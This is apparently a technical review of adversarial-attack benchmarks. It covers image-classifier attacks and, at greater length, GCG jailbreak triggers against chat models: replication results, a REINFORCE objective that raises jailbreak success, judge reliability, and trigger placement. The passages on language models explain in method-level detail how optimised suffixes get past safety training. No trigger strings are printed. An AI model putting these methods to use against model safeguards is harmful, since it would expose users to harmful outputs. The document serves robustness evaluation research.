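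An attack that never succeeds has an area equal to clean accuracy times ε₀. The numerator is therefore how much the attack being tested improves on complete failure, and the denominator is the largest improvement anyone has achieved.

If a network has a clean accuracy of 0.9 and an ε₀ of 2, an attack that fails completely gives an area of 1.8. If the attack's area is 0.9 and the ensemble's is 0.6, local optimality is (1.8 − 0.9) / (1.8 − 0.6) = 0.9 / 1.2 = 0.75. A score of 1 means the attack matched the best known perturbation on every image.

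An attack's global optimality on a dataset is the mean of its local scores across all networks. An attack that scores 0.95, 0.50 and 0.50 on three networks has a global score of 0.65, so it ranks below one that scores 0.75 on each, although a test on the first network alone would have ranked it higher. The mean can still hide a failure on one network. Scores of 1.00, 1.00 and 0.25 also average 0.75, so the lowest score also matters when choosing a generator for an unfamiliar network.

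### Which attacks led

AttackBench ranks attacks separately for four ways of measuring the size of a perturbation. The scores below are global optimality, in per cent.

| Measure of size | Leader on CIFAR-10 | Leader on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Number of values changed (ℓ0) | σ-zero, 98.4 | σ-zero, 99.8 |
| Total change (ℓ1) | PDPGD, 93.2 | APGD, 98.0 |
| Straight-line distance (ℓ2) | DDN and APGD, 92.9 | DDN, 98.6 |
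| Largest single change (ℓ∞) | APGDt, 97.6 | APGDt, 99.2 |

APGDt is a version of APGD that targets several wrong labels in turn and keeps the best result. No attack reached 100 per cent, so a combination should do better than any single attack. The AutoAttack suite is based on this idea.

None of the leading attacks uses a fixed step size. Plain PGD does, and one version of it still scored 93.2 per cent on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ norm. Mądry and colleagues had called PGD universal for that norm.

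The local scores are more informative about generality. These are for the ℓ0 attacks on the five CIFAR-10 networks, in per cent:

| Attack | Undefended | Provable defence | Adversarial training, first network | Obscured gradients | Adversarial training, second network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ-zero | 97.2 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 96.7 | 99.8 |
| FMN | 87.5 | 84.5 | 83.4 | 92.8 | 78.4 |
| VFGA | 66.9 | 94.3 | 74.2 | 87.5 | 78.2 |
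| PGD-ℓ0 | 51.0 | 86.9 | 42.6 | 91.0 | 61.8 |
| PDPGD | 28.4 | 58.5 | 14.5 | 50.9 | 44.2 |

σ-zero's score hardly varies. PGD-ℓ0 comes within six points of it on the network with obscured gradients but gets less than half its score on the first adversarially trained network, so an evaluator who knew only the former result would badly overrate PGD-ℓ0. PDPGD is last on all five networks, yet it leads the CIFAR-10 ranking for ℓ1. A change in the constraint can evidently matter as much to a generator as a change of network.

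### One algorithm in several programs

Implementations of the same attack sometimes differed more than different attacks did. On CIFAR-10 with the ℓ1 measure, the original version of APGD scored 90.9 per cent, while the version in ART, a widely used library, scored about 26 per cent. The ART version restarts from five random points by default and the original from one. The extra restarts used up the query limit at one perturbation size before the attack could try smaller ones. Five restarts may be sensible for a user with no query limit, so the low score comes from combining that default with this limit.

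The gap for APGD on ImageNet is more troubling. Under the ℓ∞ measure, the version in the AdvLib library scored 97.0 per cent and the original 39.1, although the two had performed about equally on CIFAR-10. Cinà and colleagues noticed that the two programs minimise different losses by default. The original uses the log-probability of the correct label, while AdvLib uses a ratio of differences between the network's scores, which stays the same if all the scores are multiplied by a constant. If the loss explains the gap, the original's default more than halved the attack's score on ImageNet despite doing no visible harm on CIFAR-10.

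The team says that it found five programming errors, but it itemises three crashes and a missing feature:

- The original code for an attack called BB crashes unless every image in the batch is already misclassified at the start.
- DeepFool in the TorchAttacks library crashes on a batch that contains a label equal to the number of classes.
- FMN in the Foolbox library crashes while projecting under the ℓ0 measure.
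- Only AdvLib lets a fixed-limit attack use a different ε for each image.

Unlike code that crashes, weak attack code may run to the end without any warning. One check is to remove the limit on perturbation size, since an attack should then always succeed. Foolbox's BB succeeded on only 38 to 43 per cent of CIFAR-10 images in this check, depending on the measure, which exposes a fault. ART's APGD succeeded on 98.8 per cent under ℓ1, so the check would have missed its low optimality almost entirely.

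### A reference that can move

Local optimality compares an attack with the best of the attacks tested, which may be far from the true optimum. The tested attacks all follow gradients, so on a network that obscures its gradients they could all miss the same adversarial inputs. They could then all score well even though much smaller perturbations exist. An attack's score can also fall even if the attack hasn't changed. If a new attack lowered the ensemble's area in the worked example from 0.6 to 0.4, with ε₀ still at 2, the older attack's score would drop from 0.75 to about 0.64.

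The team designed the AttackBench leaderboard to handle such changes, since it can recompute every score from stored results without re-running the old attacks. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) lists σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD as the consistent leaders, but it summarises the same 102 implementations and nine networks, so it is not a second test of the ranking.

AttackBench supports the fairly strong claim that its top-ranked attacks work on several networks and against several defences without retuning. But all nine networks perform the same task, and each attack only has to cause a wrong label.

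### From captions to object detection

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) moved attacks between tasks in *Bridging the Task Gap*. They started from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million images paired with text. CLIP converts an image and a caption into lists of numbers and learns to make the lists similar when the image and caption belong together. Other researchers have adapted CLIP to finer-grained tasks. DenseCLIP finds and labels the objects in an image, and ZegCLIP labels every pixel.

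Liu and colleagues attacked CLIP on caption retrieval, where it has to rank the right caption first, and DenseCLIP on object detection. They used PGD to change only the image, with the same limit on pixel changes throughout. They measured success as the relative drop in the model's performance, so a fall in retrieval accuracy from 40 to 10 per cent would count as 75 per cent success.

| How they built the input | Success against detection (DenseCLIP) | Success against retrieval (CLIP) |
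|---|---|---|
| PGD on CLIP | 15.8% | 99.8% |
| PGD on DenseCLIP | 100.0% | 9.0% |
| PGD on both losses jointly | 100.0% | 15.7% |
| Two stages, DenseCLIP then CLIP | 78.8% | 99.5% |

PGD destroyed performance on both tasks when it was run with each task's model and loss. The inputs it produced for one model did not transfer to the other, even though DenseCLIP's image encoder started from CLIP's weights. Liu and colleagues suggest that inputs built on DenseCLIP overfit to features that matter only for detection, such as the boxes drawn around objects. They also write in the abstract that inputs from fine-grained tasks often have more potential to transfer than inputs from CLIP, but in the table, transfer from DenseCLIP to CLIP is weaker than transfer from CLIP to DenseCLIP.

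### Gradients that point in different directions

The joint attack failed on CLIP even though CLIP's loss was part of its objective. Liu and colleagues attribute this to gradient conflict, where a change that helps one objective hurts the other. They found that the gradients from CLIP and the derivative model often pointed in different directions and that the derivative model's gradients tended to dominate.

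Take an image of two pixels. The generator wants to raise both models' losses on the correct answer, and the gradients are:

- detection: (4, −2)
- retrieval: (−1, 1)

Multiplying the matching entries of the two gradients and adding the products gives −4 − 2 = −6, and the negative result means the gradients conflict. Their sum is (3, −1). PGD uses only the signs, so with a step of 0.1 it changes the pixels by (0.1, −0.1). The detection loss rises by 4 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.6, but the retrieval loss falls by 0.2. The generator is making the retrieval task easier, but the combined loss doesn't show this because the larger detection gradient still makes it rise.

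Even when the gradients conflict, a single change to the image may still serve both goals. For example, a change of (0.2, 0.3) would raise the detection loss by 0.2 and the retrieval loss by 0.1, but adding the gradients and taking signs does not find it. Joint optimisation can also work well when the models perform the same task. Schaeffer and colleagues attacked eight such models together, and their images worked on all eight.

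Liu and colleagues avoid the conflict by attacking the models in sequence. The first stage raises DenseCLIP's detection loss and may use three quarters of the permitted pixel change. The second stage starts from the altered image and uses the remaining quarter to push CLIP's probabilities for the candidate captions away from what they were on the clean image. It measures the difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

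divergence = Σ p · log(p / q)

Here p is a caption's probability for the clean image and q is its probability for the altered one. The divergence is zero if the probabilities stay the same, and about 0.53 if those of two captions go from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.3 and 0.7.

The second stage could undo the first, since its gradient may still point the other way. It does less damage than this suggests, apparently because a small change is enough to disrupt CLIP's retrieval. The order of the stages matters. When the researchers attacked CLIP first and DenseCLIP second, with the same shares of the pixel change, the success rate was only 14.5 per cent against retrieval but 98.0 per cent against detection. With ZegCLIP in place of DenseCLIP and the original order, the success rates were 74.9 per cent against pixel labelling and 91.7 per cent against retrieval.

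Some of these figures are uncertain. The comparison of orders gives the two-stage method 89.8 per cent against detection, but other results for the same configuration give 78.8. It also gives the joint attack 0.0 per cent against retrieval, compared with 15.7 elsewhere. These discrepancies don't change the ranking of the methods. It matters more for generality that the researchers compared several ways of dividing the pixel change on the same models for which they report success, and that the method needs gradients from both. It can build one input for two known tasks, but these results don't show whether that input, or the three-to-one split, would work on a third.

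### Why the highest loss may not travel

*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (Niu, Xie and colleagues, International Conference on Computer Vision, 2025) compares building a transferable input to training a model. The network used to build the input corresponds to the training data, and the networks it is later meant to fool correspond to the test data. An input can overfit by exploiting a detail that only the first network has.

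The shape of the loss around an adversarial input affects how likely the input is to fool other networks. Suppose an input fools a network when its loss is above 5. On network P, one input has a loss of 10 at the top of a narrow peak (a sharp maximum), where a shift of 0.2 in any direction lowers the loss to 2. Another has a loss of only 7, but it sits on a broad hill (a flat maximum), where the same shift lowers the loss to 6. Both inputs fool P. If network Q has the same loss landscape shifted by 0.2, the first input has a loss of 2 on Q and fails, while the second has a loss of 6 and succeeds.

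Generators can look for regions where the loss is flat by sampling several points around the current image and averaging their gradients before each step. Purely random samples give unstable directions, and according to Niu and colleagues, the search then tends to end at a lower loss than it could reach. Their gradient-guided sampling (GGS) places each sample at a random distance in the direction indicated by the previous sample's gradient, and is meant to find a region where the loss is both flat and high.

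Two attack generators, GGS and the older MI-FGSM, were used to build adversarial inputs on ResNet-50, an image classifier, from 1,000 photographs. The inputs were then tested on eight other classifiers. MI-FGSM takes one gradient per step and smooths it with momentum, a running average of past gradients. It fooled ResNet-50 on 99.8 per cent of images and the other eight classifiers on an average of 28.6 per cent. GGS fooled ResNet-50 on 99.3 per cent and the others on an average of 79.9 per cent. Success on the network used to build an input is therefore a very poor predictor of success on other networks.

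GGS computes 20 gradients for every one that MI-FGSM computes, so some of its advantage may come from extra computation. An ablation that changed only how the generator picks its samples gives better evidence. With random samples, the attack's success rate on the other networks was 63.7 per cent. Guiding the samples by momentum raised success on ResNet-50 from 97.3 to 97.5 per cent but lowered success on the other networks to 58.8 per cent, whereas GGS improved both. This supports the flat-maxima explanation but does not settle it, because the researchers judged flatness from plots of the average loss along random directions, and GGS also reached higher losses.

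Niu and colleagues had much less success when the attack had to produce a particular wrong label. Inputs that GGS built on ResNet-50 worked on that network 90.7 per cent of the time, on a similar network 28.6 per cent of the time, and on each of the other seven less than 9 per cent of the time. Inputs built with MI-FGSM worked more often on ResNet-50, at 98.1 per cent, but almost never on the other networks.

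A generator chosen for transfer may therefore be a poor choice for testing a network to which the evaluator has full access. The reverse probably holds too. AttackBench ranks generators higher for finding smaller successful perturbations. These move an image only just across the boundary between two labels, so a network with a slightly different boundary may still label it correctly. An evaluator who picks a generator from the AttackBench ranking should run it again on each new network instead of reusing the images it produced for another.

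## A replication of optimised triggers on 13 language models

Zou and colleagues claimed that a single trigger found by GCG works on many harmful requests to the same model, and that it also works on models GCG had no access to during the search. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the experiment with more target models and several runs, and found that triggers mostly failed on models GCG had not searched on. GCG also did badly on some models when it searched on them directly, which matters more for whether the algorithm is general.

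The replication's title uses "universal" to mean that a trigger works across models. In this report so far, the word has meant that one trigger works on many inputs to one model. Many of the triggers that Meade and colleagues found were universal in that sense.

### The original evidence

Zou and colleagues ran GCG on 25 harmful instructions together to find a trigger that works on many requests, then tested it on 100 held-out instructions. On Vicuna-7B, an open chat model trained partly on ChatGPT's replies, the trigger succeeded on 98 per cent of the held-out instructions. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model from Meta with more thorough safety training, it succeeded on 84 per cent. AutoPrompt matched GCG on Vicuna but reached only 35 per cent on Llama 2, so a test on Vicuna alone would have shown no difference between the two algorithms.

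To test transfer, they ran GCG twice on two sizes of Vicuna together and once on a group that also included two Guanaco models. They then tried the three resulting triggers on commercial chat models, using 388 new instructions. The figures are success rates in per cent.

| Trigger | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of the two from Vicuna | 34.3 | 34.5 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
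| From Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| At least one of four works | 86.6 | 46.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The fourth trigger in the last row is the other three joined together. This row is the closest to the headline figures in the paper's introduction, but unlike the rows above it, it measures how often at least one of several triggers works. If three triggers each work on 40 per cent of instructions independently, at least one of them will work on about 78 per cent. The combined figure is useful to someone defending a model against a persistent attacker, but it overstates how well a typical GCG trigger transfers. For PaLM-2, the researchers also sampled eight replies to each prompt and counted a success if any of them was harmful.

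Zou and colleagues described these as the first results to show reliable transfer of automatically generated triggers. But during their run on four models, success on the commercial models rose over the first half of the search and then fell, although the loss on the source models did not get worse. They took this as a sign of overfitting, which also makes some adversarial images ineffective on other networks.

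### How the replication worked

Meade and colleagues used 13 open models. Six of them (two each from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families) had gone through preference training for safety, in which developers adjust a model according to which of several replies people or another model prefer. The other seven, which include Vicuna, Guanaco, Koala, MPT and OpenChat, had not. Most of these seven learned to refuse, to the extent that they do, by imitating example conversations.

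Meade and colleagues took the three groups of source models that Zou and colleagues had used or tested (Vicuna-7B alone, both Vicunas, and both Vicunas with both Guanacos) and ran GCG three times on each. Every run used the same 25 instructions, drawn from a subset of the original collection that other researchers had chosen for its variety. The full collection is repetitive, with one word appearing in 25 of its instructions. Meade and colleagues also used the 25 instructions from the GCG runs to test transfer, so they tested the triggers on new models but not on new requests.

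They also replaced the judge. The original judge searched replies for typical phrases of refusal, and the new one was Llama Guard, a model trained to recognise harmful content. Their measure was

change in success rate = rate with the trigger − rate without the trigger

with any negative result set to zero.

Subtracting the rate without the trigger matters because that rate differs so much between models. Koala-7B gave harmful replies to 32 per cent of the instructions without a trigger, Guanaco-7B to 16 per cent and both Llama 2 models to none. If a trigger got harmful replies to 40 per cent of the instructions on both Koala and Llama 2, it would have added 8 points on Koala and 40 on Llama 2. An evaluator who looked only at raw rates could credit the trigger with harmful replies that the model would have given without it.

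Setting negative results to zero before averaging can only raise the average. It also prevents losses from one trigger from cancelling gains from another, so an average change of zero means that no trigger in the group raised the success rate.

### Transfer to other models

The average change was exactly zero on three of the preference-trained models: Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B. None of the three had given a harmful reply to the 25 instructions without a trigger, so it appears that none of the nine triggers produced one either. The triggers also worked very poorly on the other preference-trained models.

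Triggers transferred inconsistently to the remaining models. Those from two of the three source groups had some effect on MPT-7B, and those from the groups containing only Vicuna worked on Guanaco-7B. OpenChat-3.5-7B resisted the triggers even though it had no preference training for safety, so the type of training does not fully explain the differences in transfer.

Meade and colleagues tested whether triggers from Vicuna fail on Llama 2 because Vicuna's weaker training makes it too easy to attack. They ran GCG on the preference-trained models themselves, singly and in pairs from the same family, to see whether triggers that overcome stronger training transfer better. No trigger transferred to a Llama 2 model that GCG had not searched on. Triggers did not transfer between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 in either direction, although both models come from the same developer.

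Nine runs are a small sample. If one GCG run in four produced a trigger that worked on Llama 2, nine independent runs would still all fail about 7.5 per cent of the time. The replication is therefore good evidence that such triggers are not easy to get, but much weaker evidence that they are rare. Meade and colleagues claim only that GCG does not dependably find triggers that transfer to preference-trained models, not that no such triggers exist.

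### Failure on the model under attack

When GCG searched on Llama2-13B-Chat and the researchers tested the three triggers on the same model, the average change was 4.0 points. Two of the triggers produced no harmful replies, so the third must have worked on three of the 25 instructions, each of which is worth 4 points. When GCG searched on both Llama 2 models together, two of the three triggers again failed on every instruction.

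These failures do not involve transfer between models, so they are direct evidence against GCG's generality. They also limit what the transfer experiments can show about Llama 2 as a source, because a trigger that has no effect on the model it was optimised on cannot show whether effective triggers transfer to other models.

Meade and colleagues call GCG unreliable on a model if most runs fail to find a good trigger, and call transfer inconsistent if a trigger from one source group fails on most other models. GCG was unreliable on Llama2-13B-Chat. It was fairly reliable on Vicuna, but the triggers it found there transferred inconsistently. An evaluator testing a new model can get around inconsistent transfer by rerunning the search on that model, but an unreliable search may make the model look safe.

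The researchers also checked their version of GCG by repeating part of the original experiment with randomly chosen instructions and the original judge. Success rates are in per cent, and the standard deviation is across the three runs.

| Model and instructions | Zou and colleagues | Best of three runs | Average of three runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, used in the search | 100.0 | 96.2 | 88.5 | 13.3 |
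| Vicuna-7B, new | 98.0 | 93.3 | 75.8 | 20.8 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, used in the search | 88.0 | 84.6 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, new | 84.0 | 59.7 | 38.0 | 19.8 |

The best runs come close to the original figures, except on new instructions for Llama 2. Meade and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the random choice of instructions. They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. The original numbers were therefore real, but 88 per cent is a misleading guide to what a single run of GCG achieves on Llama 2, where the average was 50 per cent with a very large spread.

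Limited compute may also explain the shortfall on Llama2-13B-Chat. Each search ran for at most 24 hours, and Meade and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that some had not converged by then. They argue that this was already more computation than an ordinary attacker would have available. That is a fair point about attackers, but a developer testing a model's robustness may be able to search for much longer.

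### Models that refuse but do not resist

GCG did far better on models that had learned to refuse from examples than on models trained on preferences. Meade and colleagues trained a model of the first kind by fine-tuning the base version of Llama 2 7B on replies written by Llama2-7B-Chat. Without a trigger, this model gave harmful replies to an average of 0.2 per cent of instructions across five benchmarks, compared with 1.0 per cent for one of the preference-trained Starling models. Yet GCG found effective triggers for it within the first few steps of the search, while the Starling model and Llama2-7B-Chat itself were slow and difficult to attack.

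On models of this kind, the triggers also worked well on new requests. The researchers tested them on 25 unseen instructions from the original collection and on four other benchmarks of 40 to 178 instructions each. For all four models they discuss in detail, the triggers raised the success rate more on the unseen instructions than on those used in the search. The triggers worked almost as well on three of the other benchmarks, including one about hate speech, a subject unlike most of the instructions GCG used.

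The effect was clearly smaller on the last benchmark, Q-Harm. The benchmark itself may partly explain this, because one of the three sample instructions the researchers print from it is a harmless geography question, and a correct answer to it would be harmless with or without a trigger. The researchers also note that the instructions in all five benchmarks are similar in length, so the triggers might do worse on longer requests.

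This supports the first of Zou and colleagues' two claims, at least for models without preference training. A trigger that works on some requests to such a model will probably work on many others.

### The fixed target as a cause of failure

A defender of GCG can answer that its search rule is sound but its target is wrong. GCG usually searches for a trigger that makes the model begin its response with a fixed phrase agreeing to the request. Zou and colleagues chose this target for practical reasons. A full harmful answer would be specific to one request, and the model might be more likely to word it differently. Rewarding only the first word of agreement could produce a trigger that makes the model ignore the request and agree to something else, such as telling a joke. An opening that agrees and restates the request avoids both problems, provided that the model then goes on to comply.

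Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, argue that models often do not. In one of their examples, GCG found a trigger that gave the target opening a probability of more than 60 per cent on Gemma 1.1 7B, and the model then completed the reply harmlessly. They call such an objective inconsistent, because a lower loss does not always mean a more successful attack. Even a perfect search could then fail. (This is a different use of the word from "inconsistent transfer".)

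Their replacement scores whole replies. At each step, the generator samples a few replies from the model, and a judge gives each a score between 0 and 1. The search then tries to make the replies with high scores more likely and those with low scores less likely. REINFORCE, an older method from reinforcement learning, supplies the rule for doing this when the score itself has no usable gradient with respect to the input. In the version used here, each reply gets a weight:

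weight of a reply = its score − average score of the other replies

Suppose a tester wants a weather assistant to answer in rhyme, and three sampled replies score 0.9, 0.3 and 0 for rhyming. Each reply's weight is its score minus the average of the other two, which gives 0.9 − 0.15 = 0.75, 0.3 − 0.45 = −0.15 and 0 − 0.6 = −0.6. The search looks for changes to the input that make the first reply more likely and the third much less likely. The tester doesn't have to guess in advance how a rhyming forecast would begin, and the target replies can change during the search. The fixed target is a special case of this objective, in which the only "sample" is always the same string with a score of 1.

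### What the new objective changed

Geisler and colleagues compared the two objectives on 200 harmful instructions, with a separate search for each. They used GCG and a version of PGD for text, which, like GBDA, searches over blends of tokens. They kept both algorithms' settings unchanged instead of tuning them for each model. Success rates are in per cent.

| Model | GCG, fixed target | GCG, sampled replies | PGD, fixed target | PGD, sampled replies |
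|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57 | 88 | 56 | 82 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63 | 87 | 54 | 84 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 56 | 17 | 22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35 | 73 | 57 | 69 |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86 | 95 | 87 | 94 |

The new objective helped in all ten comparisons, though PGD gained little on Llama 2. It also raised GCG's success rate from 2 to 23 per cent against a defended version of Llama 3 8B.

Two features of the design could have exaggerated the new objective's advantage. First, for GCG, the judge that scored replies during the search also decided whether the finished attack had succeeded, so the search could have exploited that judge's mistakes. For PGD, the researchers used a different judge during the search and success still rose, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Second, the new objective needs more computation at each step. When the researchers compared the methods by running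 time on Llama 3 8B and let ordinary GCG run for ten times its usual number of steps, the new objective still did better over most of the range.

In a further experiment on Llama 3 8B, Geisler and colleagues varied GCG's shortlisting and its final choice separately. They still got a high success rate when they shortlisted with the old fixed target, as long as they used sampled replies to choose among the candidates. Even random swaps did much better than ordinary GCG when the final choice was based on sampled replies. On this model, GCG was apparently already proposing useful swaps but choosing among them by the wrong measure.

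Adding one random reply to the fixed target left the success rate on Llama 3 8B at about 35 per cent. A random sample from a well-trained model is nearly always a refusal, so it gives the search little guidance. The rate rose to 56 per cent when the objective also kept the most likely harmful reply found so far, and to 73 per cent when it included the model's single most likely reply.

The fixed target cannot explain all the results of the replication. Meade and colleagues saw large differences between runs on Llama-2-7B-Chat with the same objective, so the path of the search must matter too. A better objective might reduce these differences, but Geisler and colleagues ran only one trial per instruction, so they could not measure them. They also did not test whether triggers found with the new objective transfer to other models. A later section describes a controlled comparison of different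 target strings.

### Which of the 2024 conclusions still hold

GCG now often succeeds against preference-trained models, which Meade and colleagues concluded were extremely hard to attack even when GCG searches on them directly. The replication includes four of the five models from the 2025 comparison, three of them preference-trained. On these three, GCG succeeded between 56 and 88 per cent of the time with sampled replies, and between 32 and 63 per cent with the old objective. The old objective's success rates may be this high partly because each trigger had to work on one instruction rather than 25.

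The ranking of the models has held up better. Vicuna is still the easiest to attack and Llama 2 the hardest, but the gaps between them have shrunk. Vicuna's success rate was 29 points above the smaller Gemma model's with GCG and a fixed target, but only 7 points above it with sampled replies, so much of Gemma's apparent advantage came from the choice of objective. Llama 2's advantage over Vicuna fell less, from 54 points to 39.

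Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) studied transfer with far more runs in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. They ran GCG from 100 random starting seeds on each of 100 instructions, producing 10,000 triggers for each of four open models. Triggers did transfer between two safety-trained models, but unevenly. Those found on Llama 3.2, which is harder to attack, worked better on Qwen 2.5 than Qwen's did on Llama 3.2. This agrees with the 2024 finding that a trigger's success depends a lot on the target's own weakness, but the conclusion that triggers generally don't transfer to safety-trained models now looks too strong.

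Ball and colleagues also found triggers that failed on the instruction used in the search but worked on others. Similarity in meaning between two instructions explained less than 5 per cent of the variation in whether triggers transferred on any model. When the statistical model also allowed for differences among instructions and among triggers, it explained between 61 and 79 per cent. Triggers transferred more often when they moved the language model's internal activity further from a pattern associated with refusal. The researchers estimated this pattern by comparing the model's activity on harmful and harmless prompts.

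Results depend so much on the particular trigger that a single GCG run is a poor basis for judging either the algorithm or the model. Meade and colleagues asked researchers to report how many runs a success rate is based on and to test on a wide set of models in future studies. Their three runs per source group were enough to show the variation on Llama 2, but too few to estimate how often a run succeeds.

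## The same algorithm with other prompts, trigger positions and success judges

Meade and colleagues changed the judge as well as the models, so some of the difference between their results and the original ones may come from how each team counted success. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) showed how much the judge matters in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* by applying two judges to GCG attacks on the same models. The models were Alibaba's Qwen2.5-0.5B, Meta's LLaMA-3.2-1B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The number before the B in each name is the approximate number of parameters, or adjustable weights, in billions.

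### Two prompt sets and two judges

The safety prompts came from AdvBench, the collection of harmful instructions that Zou and colleagues published with GCG. For the coding prompts, the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to write 100 requests for harmful scripts. They ran the attack ten times on each prompt, using different random seeds. The table gives average success rates in per cent, with standard deviations in brackets.

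| Model | Prompts | Refusal-phrase judge | GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Safety | 93.3 (2.1) | 62.6 (3.5) |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Coding | 92.7 (2.4) | 66.1 (4.4) |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | Safety | 68.7 (5.1) | 39.9 (3.2) |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | Coding | 80.6 (3.5) | 63.4 (3.9) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Safety | not used | 4.0 (2.0) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Coding | not used | 12.3 (4.2) |

The first judge counts an attack as successful if the reply contains no stock phrase of refusal, such as an apology. Tan and colleagues call it "prefix-based" because refusals usually come in the opening words of a reply. GPT-4o judges whether the whole reply would help someone do harm, and the success rates it gave were 17 to 31 percentage points lower.

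The phrase check wrongly counts an attack as successful when the model refuses in unlisted words, writes about another subject or produces nonsense. It can also wrongly count an attack as failed when the model apologises and then complies. The check failed almost completely on GPT-OSS-20B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers and rarely uses the listed phrases in that reasoning, so Tan and colleagues used only GPT-4o to judge its responses.

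### How a judge can reverse a ranking

Suppose the developers of a cooking assistant have told it not to give dessert recipes, and two generators each try to get one out of it ten times. These outcomes are invented:

| Reply | Generator A | Generator B | Phrase check | Whole-reply judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses with a listed phrase | 1 | 4 | Failure | Failure |
| Refuses in other words | 2 | 0 | Success | Failure |
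| Nonsense or another subject | 4 | 1 | Success | Failure |
| Gives a dessert recipe | 3 | 5 | Success | Success |

Generator A scores 90 per cent to Generator B's 60 per cent on the phrase check, but 30 per cent to B's 50 per cent when the judge reads the whole reply. A is better at preventing the usual refusal, but B gets recipes more often.

Tan and colleagues came close to such a reversal when they tested T-GCG, their variant of GCG that sometimes accepts a swap slightly worse than the best it has checked, so that the search can escape dead ends. On LLaMA-3.2-1B with safety prompts, T-GCG scored 73.6 per cent against GCG's 68.7 on the phrase check, but 37.8 against 39.9 with GPT-4o as judge. Both differences are within the variation between runs. The 73.6 per cent also comes from the better of two T-GCG configurations, and the other did worse than GCG with both judges. A team that used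 only the phrase check could still easily have reported an improvement.

Judges that read the whole reply make mistakes too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares several of them with human ratings of 6,642 replies to attacks, all of which an automatic judge had already marked as harmful. People rated only 1,437 of them as harmful. Four other judges, which did not include GPT-4o, did only slightly better than chance on average. The sample leaves out the plain refusals that make up most of an attack's output and are easy to recognise, so this result doesn't mean that the judges get nearly half of all replies wrong.

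False approvals inflate an attack's measured success rate most when the attack makes many attempts. One attack in the audit samples up to 10,000 replies per request and keeps the one that a judge rates most harmful. If a judge wrongly approves one harmless reply in 1,000, and its errors are independent, it will almost certainly approve at least one of 10,000 harmless replies.

### Are coding prompts easier to attack?

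Tan and colleagues conclude that coding prompts are consistently more vulnerable than safety prompts, and suggest that models have more trouble recognising harmful intent in requests for code. The results clearly support this conclusion on LLaMA-3.2-1B, where the success rate judged by GPT-4o was 23.5 points higher for coding prompts. On Qwen2.5-0.5B the difference was only 3.5 points, about one standard deviation, and the success rate measured by the phrase check was slightly lower for coding prompts. On GPT-OSS-20B, both rates were low. The standard deviations also understate the uncertainty, because they come from repeated runs on the same prompts and leave out how much results would vary with other prompts.

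Both sets consist of harmful requests, so the comparison is between harmful instructions of many kinds and requests for harmful code, all written by one model from one example, rather than between safety and coding. The two sets may differ in how serious or specific the requests are, as well as in whether the answer is a program. Chouldechova and colleagues make a similar criticism of an earlier study, which reported that political requests had the highest attack success rate on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, at over 0.80. They argue that the study's prompts did not properly represent what the usage policy prohibits.

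Success may also mean different things for the two sets. The GPT-4o judge received only the reply, not the request. Prose about a crime usually names the crime, but a script that deletes files could be part of an attack or routine maintenance. If harmful intent is harder to recognise in code, this affects the judge as well as the model under attack, and the judge's errors could raise or lower the measured success rate on the coding set.

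The judge didn't run the code, and the sample that Tan and colleagues print begins with placeholders for the server address and login details. The human raters in *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted code as harmful even if it would not run, as long as the model had tried to comply. Requiring working code would probably lower the success rate far more for coding prompts than for requests such as writing abusive speeches.

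Success rates without a trigger are also missing for the two smaller models, so it is unclear how much of LLaMA-3.2-1B's 63.4 per cent success rate is due to GCG. GPT-OSS-20B's rate without a trigger was close to zero. A fairer test would pair requests with the same harmful aim, one for prose and one for code, have people judge the replies, and measure success rates without a trigger for both kinds of request.

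### Do larger models resist better?

With GPT-4o as judge, the success rate on the safety prompts fell from 62.6 to 39.9 to 4.0 per cent as the models got larger. Tan and colleagues suggest that larger models have more complicated loss surfaces, which are harder to search. But they tested only one model of each size, all from different developers, so they cannot separate the effect of size from that of training. GPT-OSS-20B also reasons before it answers, unlike the other two. On coding prompts, the two smaller models had almost equal success rates.

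The search may have been too weak for the largest model. Tan and colleagues kept it short and checked relatively few candidates per step to save computation. These limits may matter more on a model that is harder to attack.

Other studies also provide evidence against a simple effect of model size. When Geisler and colleagues ran ordinary GCG on two Gemma models from the same family, it succeeded slightly more often on the larger one. A 2026 study of trigger position found success rates ranging from 11 to 94 per cent on five models of about the same size.

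### A trigger before or after the request

That study, *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026), used 100 AdvBench requests and five chat models with about 7 billion parameters each. For each model, it ran GCG with the trigger after the request, the usual position, and again with the trigger before the request. It then tested the finished triggers in both positions. GPT-4 scored each request and reply together from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. The rates are percentages.

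| Model | Searched before, tested before | Searched before, either place works | Searched after, tested after | Searched after, either place works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 10 | 15 | 11 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 | 60 | 61 | 45 | 46 |
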